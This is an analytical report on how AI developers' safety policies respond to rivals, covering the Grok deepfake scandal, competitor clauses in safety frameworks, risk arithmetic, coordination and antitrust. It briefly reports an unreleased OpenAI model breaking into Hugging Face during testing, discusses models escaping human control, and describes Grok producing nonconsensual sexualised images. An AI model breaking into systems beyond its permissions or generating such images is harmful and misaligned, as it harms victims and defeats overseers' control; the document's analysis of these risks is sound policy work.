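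Neither change allowed users to undress real people. Google and OpenAI both banned this, but their bans did not always work. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok scandal, Wired reported that people were using both companies' chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. The two companies were still more careful than xAI on this issue, but they may have escaped comparable attention partly because their chatbots did not post the results under the victim's own photograph.

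After the scandal broke, no major rival announced that it would permit such images, so there is no sign of an erosion gain, at least on this point.

### Whom the laws cover

The first investigations could concentrate on X because Grok was part of a social network. British law treats an AI-generated image shared on such a network like any other user's post. Katten's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. The broader measures apply to many more companies.

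| Measure | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation, from January 2026 | X |
| The European Commission's investigation, from January 2026 | X |
| US Take It Down Act, with duties for platforms from May 2026 | Platforms that host users' content |
| Ofcom's measures against illegal intimate images, due in autumn 2026 | Tech firms generally |
| EU ban on AI nudification tools, from December 2026 | Such tools, whoever makes them |

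The scandal can't explain all of these rules. The American law dates from May 2025, seven months before people began using Grok in this way. Ofcom (2026) was addressing the whole industry when it warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to act on intimate images. The clearest link to Grok is in Britain, where the government promised in February 2026 to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, cited the action against Grok when he announced this.

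That promise is a form of blame spillover for other chatbot makers, since they face new duties partly because of what a rival did. It resembles the experiments where people blamed AIs in general for one assistant's misconduct, although lawmakers also have a good reason not to write a law about a single company. The extra burden may be small for a firm that already blocks such images, and general rules could even help it by making less careful competitors pay for similar safeguards.

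### Why the reactions differed

ChatGPT's mistakes mostly affected people who had chosen to use it and could check its answers, whereas Grok's images showed women and children who had not consented. Many of them had only posted an ordinary photograph. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities and politicians among the victims, and they could easily publicize their complaints.

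ChatGPT was also useful despite its errors, since a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten can still help someone draft a letter or fix a computer program. Few people would defend Grok's ability to undress strangers in images as useful, and xAI could remove it without making Grok worse at anything else.

Existing laws also let regulators act against Grok within days. Sexual images of children had long been illegal, and many countries had recently banned intimate deepfakes. No comparable law required a chatbot to tell the truth, so a regulator that disliked ChatGPT's hallucinations in 2022 would have had little to enforce.

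Grok's history helps separate these explanations from public opinion of Musk or xAI. The company and chatbot were the same in both scandals, but the antisemitic posts of July 2025 had much milder consequences than the images of January 2026. The posts mainly attacked a group, and much hateful speech is legal in the United States, while the images showed identifiable people and often broke the law. The comparison is imperfect because the posts lasted less than a day and the images kept coming for weeks. A second scandal may also have exhausted regulators' patience.

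Google had made a similar distinction in its release standards three years earlier. While rushing to catch up with ChatGPT, it was prepared to accept a score of 80% on fairness but still required 100% on child safety.

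## Clauses that let AI companies lower safeguards when rivals do

Google decided how far to lower its release standards only after ChatGPT came out. Several AI companies have since set out in advance how a competitor's conduct could lead them to lower theirs. These terms appear in their *safety frameworks*, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. A brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, found that at least six of them judged risk partly by comparison with other companies' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*).

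These policies resemble Uber's 30-day rule of 2013. An AI company with such a clause keeps certain safeguards until a rival operates without them. Like Uber, it announces that it will take advantage of the weaker norm before doing so. The possible harm is much greater in AI. OpenAI's framework covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

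### Marginal risk and total risk

*Total risk* is the chance of some harm from all causes. *Marginal risk* is what one product adds to the existing risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack would have a 1% chance of happening each year in a world without AI. The models already on the market raise this to 4%, and a new model would raise the total risk to 4.2%. The new model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points compared with today's market, but AI as a whole would have added 3.2 points.

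Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give good data on their probability. A company can give two models the same test and see which helps an attacker more, even if nobody knows how likely an attack is.

How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Rivals' releases don't change that baseline. If the baseline is instead a competitor's latest model, each careless release makes the next one look less harmful.

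Williams and colleagues point out that nuclear energy and transport also use marginal risk, but not normally in this way. An airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The nearest parallel they find is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. However, governments strictly supervise those laboratories.

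### OpenAI's four conditions

A clause tied to competitors lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival develops or releases a model that is about as capable as the company's own but has weaker safeguards. The company first confirms that this has happened and judges that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability, Critical being the more dangerous level, and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions:

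1. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The clause could lead to that, but it concerns how strong the safeguards have to be, and OpenAI would still have to meet all four conditions.

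The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far two companies that accept it can lower each other's safeguards, but it doesn't protect them from a less careful third company. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 90 and a rival 60, OpenAI could drop to 61. A rival with the same rule couldn't use OpenAI's 61 as a reason to go below 60. But a third company at 20 could give both of them a reason to drop to 21.

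OpenAI's conditions also look like an attempt to keep some of the benefit of looking safer than a reckless rival. A company that announces a change and proves that it is still safer than its rival can spend less on precautions without looking as careless as the rival. But customers may not be very reassured that a company is safer than the worst one.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework does not attach the four conditions to that judgement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, redacted where it thinks necessary.

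OpenAI kept the clause when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. That document, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, has no competitor clause, but OpenAI stated in it that the *Preparedness Framework* would remain in use. In August, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI promised to revise the older framework. On 1 September, when OpenAI designated a model called Astra as its first with Critical capability, the company's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

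### How the other companies' rules differ

| Company and date of policy | What it considers about others | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjusted safeguards, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A developer has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower required safeguards, with a push for US regulation |
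| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjusted security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | The model falls below the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including downloadable models, offer similar help | Microsoft takes this into account in its risk assessment |
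| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools offer similar help | Only help beyond these counts towards its thresholds |

Google DeepMind had no such clause in its first framework, from 2024. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security, meaning protection against model theft, and the general argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

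Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally capable models, a terrorist who could carry out an attack with one could carry out the same attack with the other. Read literally, Meta's definition would make neither model critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

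A competitor's release could keep Meta's model below the threshold from the start, so Meta would not need to invoke an exception or announce a change. This makes the effect of competitors much harder for outsiders to see than under OpenAI's clause.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments.

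In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause, which it kept in the May 2025 version. The new clause applied if another developer would soon pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. That developer no longer had to be a bad actor or about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate.

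This clause was looser than the one OpenAI adopted six months later. Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and it did not promise to stay safer than that rival. In the scoring example, Anthropic could have dropped from 90 to 50 in response to a rival at 60. A rival with the same clause could then have cited Anthropic's 50 to go lower still. But Anthropic also promised to seek regulation, which might reduce the total risk, and OpenAI's clause has no equivalent.

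### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The July version, 3.4, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic plans, for instance, to maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do. These protections include filters that block dangerous requests and controls against model theft. The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends for all developers is widest for AI that could take over AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan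 includes ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal work and an outside review, but it writes that it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

The reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem, in which members of a group get worse results by acting separately than they could by acting together. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on without strong ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

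Anthropic overstates the change when it describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. That policy already included the 2024 clause on competitors. The larger change is that strict requirements are now the exception. The 2024 version applied strict safeguards unless a careless rival gave Anthropic a reason to lower them, while the 2026 version holds Anthropic to the strict industry-wide standard only in two situations, described in its appendix on competitors (Appendix A).

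- Anthropic is clearly in the lead. It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one.
- Every relevant competitor has strong safety measures.

In either situation, Anthropic commits to delay if it can't make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. "Highly capable" here means that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or is about to double, plausibly because of automated research.

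One of Anthropic's commitments applies only if every relevant competitor is demonstrably safe, so a single careless one can cancel it. If there are five relevant competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of being demonstrably safe, the chance that all five are is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other commitment applies only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead. Neither therefore applies in a close race with a reckless rival, when the public would probably most want a promise.

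Under the 2024 version, if Anthropic couldn't tell how careful a rival was, it had no basis for an exception and its strict safeguards stayed in place. Under Appendix A, the same uncertainty has the opposite effect, because Anthropic lacks the evidence that would bind it. The company acknowledges that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgement. It hopes developers will invest in showing one another that they are safe, which would give commitments like these more force.

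The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to continue development when the two commitments don't apply. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would strongly consider doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in November. But every company is free to pause, and outsiders can hold Anthropic to pausing only if it has promised to.

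The new policy requires much more explanation than the 2024 clause did, which makes the company's reasoning easier to check. Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's chief executive can't approve the report without the explicit agreement of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

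### Why it is hard to know what a rival has done

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their clauses by arguing that lowering safeguards would add little risk in certain circumstances. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably recognise those circumstances.

Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, a company would need to know how capable the rival's model is. Companies find this hard to judge even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them, because testing was taking too long to settle the question. With a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist,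 and so make its own model more dangerous.

A company using such a clause would also need to know how good the rival's safeguards are. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's answers. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. A company that sees few safeguards may have missed some, and it has a commercial interest in not looking hard. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is therefore difficult to meet and could make its clause almost unusable if applied strictly, though a company under pressure might accept weaker evidence.

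### When a second careless model adds risk

Even perfect knowledge of the rival's model wouldn't show that copying its safeguards is harmless. That depends on the kind of harm.

The argument works best for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get everything they need from one model, blocking the same help in another may achieve little. This assumes that the terrorist knows about the careless model and can easily switch to it, and Williams and colleagues question both assumptions. The terrorist might know only the more famous product, or might lack the skill and computing power to run a downloadable model. Williams and colleagues also think a second unprotected model would probably offer additional help, since two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together.

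Accidents are different because more of them happen as more people are exposed. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. A careless company with a million users harms about 10 people. If a company with 3 million users adopts the same low standard, it harms about 30 more, even though its chatbot is no worse than its rival's. The total would stay the same only if those 3 million people would otherwise have used the careless company's chatbot.

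Loss of control may be the clearest case. Imagine that two companies each have a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199

or 1.99%. The second company could truthfully point out that its model was no more dangerous than the one already in use, and it would still have almost doubled the total risk. With ten such models, the chance rises to about 9.6%. It would stay at 1% only if the models could fail solely in the same circumstances, so that the second never caused a disaster that the first would not have caused. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, in which case even the calculation for independent risks would be too low.

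The collective action argument for these clauses depends on whether one company's caution can reduce risk by itself. In Polborn's model of a safety race, only the least cautious competitor affects the chance of catastrophe, so restraint by a more cautious company protects nobody. But if each AI model carries its own risk, one company's caution lowers the total risk whatever its rivals do. Anthropic is right that it can't make the world safe on its own, but its caution could still reduce the risk.

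### Sudden and gradual erosion

The clauses could also interact. Suppose a small developer releases a powerful, downloadable model with hardly any safeguards. Meta might decide that its equally capable model no longer "uniquely" enables a catastrophe and release it with fewer protections. Google DeepMind could then cite two public models with weak security, and OpenAI could use its clause to adjust its safeguards as well. All three companies would have followed their own policies, but the industry would be less careful within months. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because one defector can set the standard for everyone.

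Erosion can also happen in small steps. Suppose six companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each decision raises the total risk by 5%. Each company compares its decision with the situation it finds and concludes, correctly, that the increase is small. Together they multiply the risk by

1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34

which is an increase of 34%. If the risk began at 1%, it is now 1.34%, and fifteen such steps would more than double it. The fixed baselines described earlier would reveal this. A rule that allowed a total increase of no more than 10% from the starting point would permit the first step and block the second, since 1.05² is 1.1025.

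This is a more formal version of the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe. None of the clauses limits the combined effect of many adjustments. OpenAI's condition about overall risk comes closest, but it doesn't define a "meaningful" increase or specify whether earlier adjustments count.

### Could a company be liable for matching its rival?

A company that relaxes a safeguard because of a competitor may also have a harder time in court than one that never had it. Williams and colleagues note that the company has already acknowledged the risk, so it can't easily argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. It also can't easily argue that the safeguard was impractical after having used it. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugs without radios, showing that competitors do without a precaution is not a complete defence.

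The company might argue instead that its decision made no difference, since the attacker could have used the rival's model. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues use the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could claim that the other four would have made the worker ill anyway. If courts accepted this, nobody would be liable for the death. Some legal systems therefore drop the usual test when several defendants contributed to the same harm.

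The argument the mines might make is similar to Meta's definition of a critical model. The comparison is limited because it concerns harm to one person from several sources, and Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis. They think it would fit best where several models contribute to harming the same victim, as with fake intimate images.

### The case for lowering safeguards

The best defence of these clauses is that a safeguard can be expensive and protect almost nobody once a competitor has abandoned it. Suppose a rival has published a model that anyone can download, and a careful company has an equally capable model that it keeps secret. Guarding the secret model against the world's best hackers might cost $100 million a year. A terrorist has no reason to steal it while the other is free, so the company could probably prevent more harm by spending the money on something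 else. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies seems to accept this reasoning for security against theft when companies compare their models with openly available ones, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

Safeguards can require substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's most capable models for signs of dangerous behaviour during training and testing. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. A competitor without such a system could use that computing power to improve its product.

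A company has a good argument for dropping a safeguard that attackers can avoid by switching to a competitor's model, but a poor one for dropping a safeguard against what its own model might do. OpenAI, for example, expanded its monitoring after its own model had broken into another company's systems, and a careless competitor would not make such a break-in any less harmful.

Anthropic's version of the defence goes further by claiming that there are benefits to keeping a responsible developer near the front. That may be true, but it is very difficult to test, and a company also has commercial reasons to reach that conclusion. Any company can make the same argument, so if three companies each believe they are the responsible one, all three will carry on.

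A company that uses the clause also loses some of the benefit of looking safer than a reckless rival. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that the public may turn against companies that weaken their safeguards.

### Has any company used such a clause?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts from the summer of 2026 show no sign that either had lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce such a change. Its August statement describes stricter security, more monitoring and a two-week pause in part of its training, all because of risks from its own models. In July, Anthropic still described the situation that worried it as one that had not happened.

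Anthropic nevertheless rewrote its promise in February, giving up a stricter commitment because of what competitors might do, before any of them had triggered the 2024 clause. It kept its existing protections, so it did not make an erosion gain by dropping a precaution, but the rewrite made such a gain easier to take later.

Other companies might use a competitor's model as an excuse without the public ever finding out. OpenAI promises to announce each adjustment, but Google DeepMind's security provision and Meta's threshold come with no such promise. If a rival's release led either company to apply weaker safeguards, outsiders might see only a new model and a risk assessment that found it acceptable.

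## What this means for coordination among AI developers

A developer that can lower its own safeguards when a rival does has less reason to stop the rival. Stopping it also has drawbacks: exposing a competitor invites retaliation, binding rules would constrain the careful developer too, and someone has to negotiate and monitor any agreement. Under the payoff rule, the most a careful developer should give up to prevent one unit of a rival's recklessness is sL − E − G, the blame it would bear minus its erosion and contrast gains. With the earlier numbers (E = 3, G = 2, L = 30), a developer that bears 30% of the penalty would give up at most 4. A developer that bears 10% would give up nothing, because it gains a net 2 if the rival carries on.

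Even developers that fear being blamed for a reckless rival may not act to restrain it. Suppose three careful developers each bear a quarter of the penalty, so each would gain 2.5 if the rival were restrained. An agreement that restrains it for a cost of 4 is worth 7.5 to the three together, but none of them would pay for it alone.

A developer that hopes to use a weaker safety norm has a reason to keep quiet about its rival, whereas one that benefits from looking more careful than its rival has a reason to criticise it publicly. The critic loses that advantage, however, if the criticism works and the rival improves.

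### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help companies cooperate on safety by each developing AI responsibly on the understanding that the others will too. The last column of this table applies their factors to a developer that gains from a reckless rival.

| Factor | Cooperation is easier when | Effect of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers expect one another to cooperate | Weaker, since others may doubt a partner that profits from lapses |
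| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all are careful | Weaker, since both gains disappear if everyone is careful |
| Low exposure | A developer loses little by being careful alone | Stronger, since contrast brings it customers |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by being reckless alone | Mixed: it loses customers by contrast, but a weaker norm lowers its penalty |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody is careful | Weaker if the public gets used to the risk, stronger if blame spreads |

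Contrast with a reckless rival therefore makes it easier for a developer to be careful but gives it less reason to want an agreement that both be careful. Suppose each of two developers earns 6 if both are careful and 3 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and its rival earns 7. Both will cut corners, and an agreement that made them both careful would raise each developer's earnings by 3.

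Now suppose customers prefer the careful developer, which shifts 3 to it from the reckless one. A developer then earns 5 if it alone is careful and 4 if it alone is reckless, so each does better by being careful whatever the other does. If the rival is reckless anyway, perhaps because it misjudges its customers, an agreement is worth only 1 to the careful developer, although the public is still exposed to the rival's product.

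Calculations like these treat companies as if they cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same simplifying assumption, but they don't believe it and warn that it can be self-fulfilling. A developer that expects its rivals to act purely out of self-interest has little reason to trust them.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In their July 2026 experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han tested what makes people take risks in a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, which mattered only if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of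 ending after each further round.

The data supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with a maximum of 60%. Players' willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players whose first choice was Unsafe were also more likely to choose Unsafe later, although this result was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

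The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance in an analysis that left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose slightly with a larger lead.

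Researchers found these patterns only after the planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. The experiment also had no customers or regulators, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so it couldn't produce a contrast gain or blame spillover. It does suggest that visible caution may encourage a rival to be cautious, and that a race that starts carelessly may be hard to make more careful.

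An earlier model gives less reason to expect that setting a good example will work. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that adding players who copy their opponent's last move didn't make development safer. Sanctions could help. In the model, a safe player can slow down an unsafe one, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the safe player. A developer that gains from its rival's recklessness has even less reason to accept that slowdown.

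Sanctions can also go too far. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the model implies that developers will take risks against the common interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, faster development is better for everyone in the model, so sanctions only slow innovation. But the model includes only the developer's own loss from a disaster. If the public would suffer too, restraint would be worthwhile at much lower risks. Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids such over-regulation.

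### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started. Members had to commit to codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. In its early years, the programme did not require independent checks, and the association did not expel members that performed badly.

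*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program improved faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports on toxic releases that American plants had to file with the government. King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join.

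In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and King later found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in the industry, but by less after Responsible Care began. The programme seems to have reduced the spillover of blame, although its members had not improved faster than other companies.

Neither study settles what the programme achieved. Companies outside it may have copied its methods, in which case comparing them with members would understate its benefits. Spillover may also have fallen for other reasons, such as the new public data on each plant's toxic releases, which made it easier for investors to tell companies apart.

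An industry body can easily protect its members' reputations without making anyone safer. Outsiders can see that a company is a member but not how it behaves. Careful members give membership a good reputation, and careless members benefit from it too. In terms of Tirole's model, membership reassures customers without making them more likely to discover cheating. The industry body may also persuade politicians that new laws are unnecessary.

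An association that shields its members from one another's accidents can even weaken pressure from within the industry. For example, if it halves the total penalty for recklessness from 30 to 15, a careful company that bears 30% of the penalty goes from losing 4 for each unit of its rival's recklessness to gaining 0.5, so it no longer has a financial reason to police the other members.

AI companies have already made a somewhat similar arrangement. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech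 Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

The accord's independent audits improve on early Responsible Care. But they will help outsiders tell companies apart only if the auditors publish each company's results, and they will restrain a careless company only if a bad result has consequences.

### Which remedies change which incentives

Fixed minimum safeguards remove most of the erosion gain, because a developer can't drop below the minimum when its rival does. If E falls to zero in the payoff rule, a developer that bears 10% of the penalty goes from gaining 2 to losing 1 when its rival becomes more reckless, so it has a selfish reason to support enforcement. This works only if the minimum stays in place after someone breaks it, unlike the standards in policies with competitor clauses.

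When disclosure lets outsiders tell developers apart, the careful developer gains more from the contrast with a reckless one and takes a smaller share of the blame. This puts more pressure on the reckless developer, but it also gives the careful one less reason to want binding rules. Disclosure may therefore do more to deter recklessness than to win support for an agreement.

The most useful information may also help competitors. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and identify which findings depended on redacted material, but outsiders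 could check little of the evidence behind those conclusions.

Standard measurements might reveal less of this sensitive detail. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would help outsiders compare developers only if several published them the same way.

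Liability makes the company that caused the harm pay for it, which lowers the careful developer's share of the penalty and makes recklessness less profitable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that liability alone can't ensure safety. It can fall short because a catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth, and because a careless industry can weaken the standard of care that courts apply.

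Incident reporting lets developers learn from one another's failures. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A company that does so gives up some of its contrast gain, because it treats a rival's accident as a warning about its own models.

Reporting needs to be mandatory, because otherwise an honest company may look worse than one that hides its incidents. People may also get used to a steady stream of reports, as participants in Pillai and colleagues' experiment did with repeated headlines. Reports would probably weaken norms less if they led to visible corrections.

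Governments can also reward careful developers, as San Francisco did when it gave its limited scooter permits to two companies that had waited. In AI, they could do this with public contracts. But a developer that doesn't need the rewards may carry on as before.

### Agreements under competition law

A direct agreement could make every participant more careful at once, but American competition law makes some agreements risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

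Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that an agreement to pause development when a model shows dangerous capabilities may be the most useful form of cooperation, but that a court could easily see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output. A safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

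Sharing safety research is easier to defend. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones. Even a collaboration that courts would probably allow can seem too risky if companies don't know how the authorities will react.

Congress could reduce this uncertainty by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that exempts companies from competition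 law when they share information about cybersecurity threats.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also act without Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a particular plan. A developer that benefits from the lack of an agreement may use legal uncertainty as an excuse, so its willingness to ask for a review would be some evidence that it wants an agreement.

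### Proposals from November and December 2026

Several developers publicly favoured slowing down by late 2026. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported it more cautiously, but the White House pushed back. Agreeing on terms was harder than supporting the idea. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get all the leading developers to agree.

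In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that governments should be able to block a dangerous model's release and also its training or use inside the company.

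Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though he says his estimates are highly uncertain. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

Anthropic took some smaller steps without waiting for legislation. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to try a 14-day waiting period. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because other research continues. The delay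 may therefore set Anthropic back more than it slows progress towards dangerous AI.

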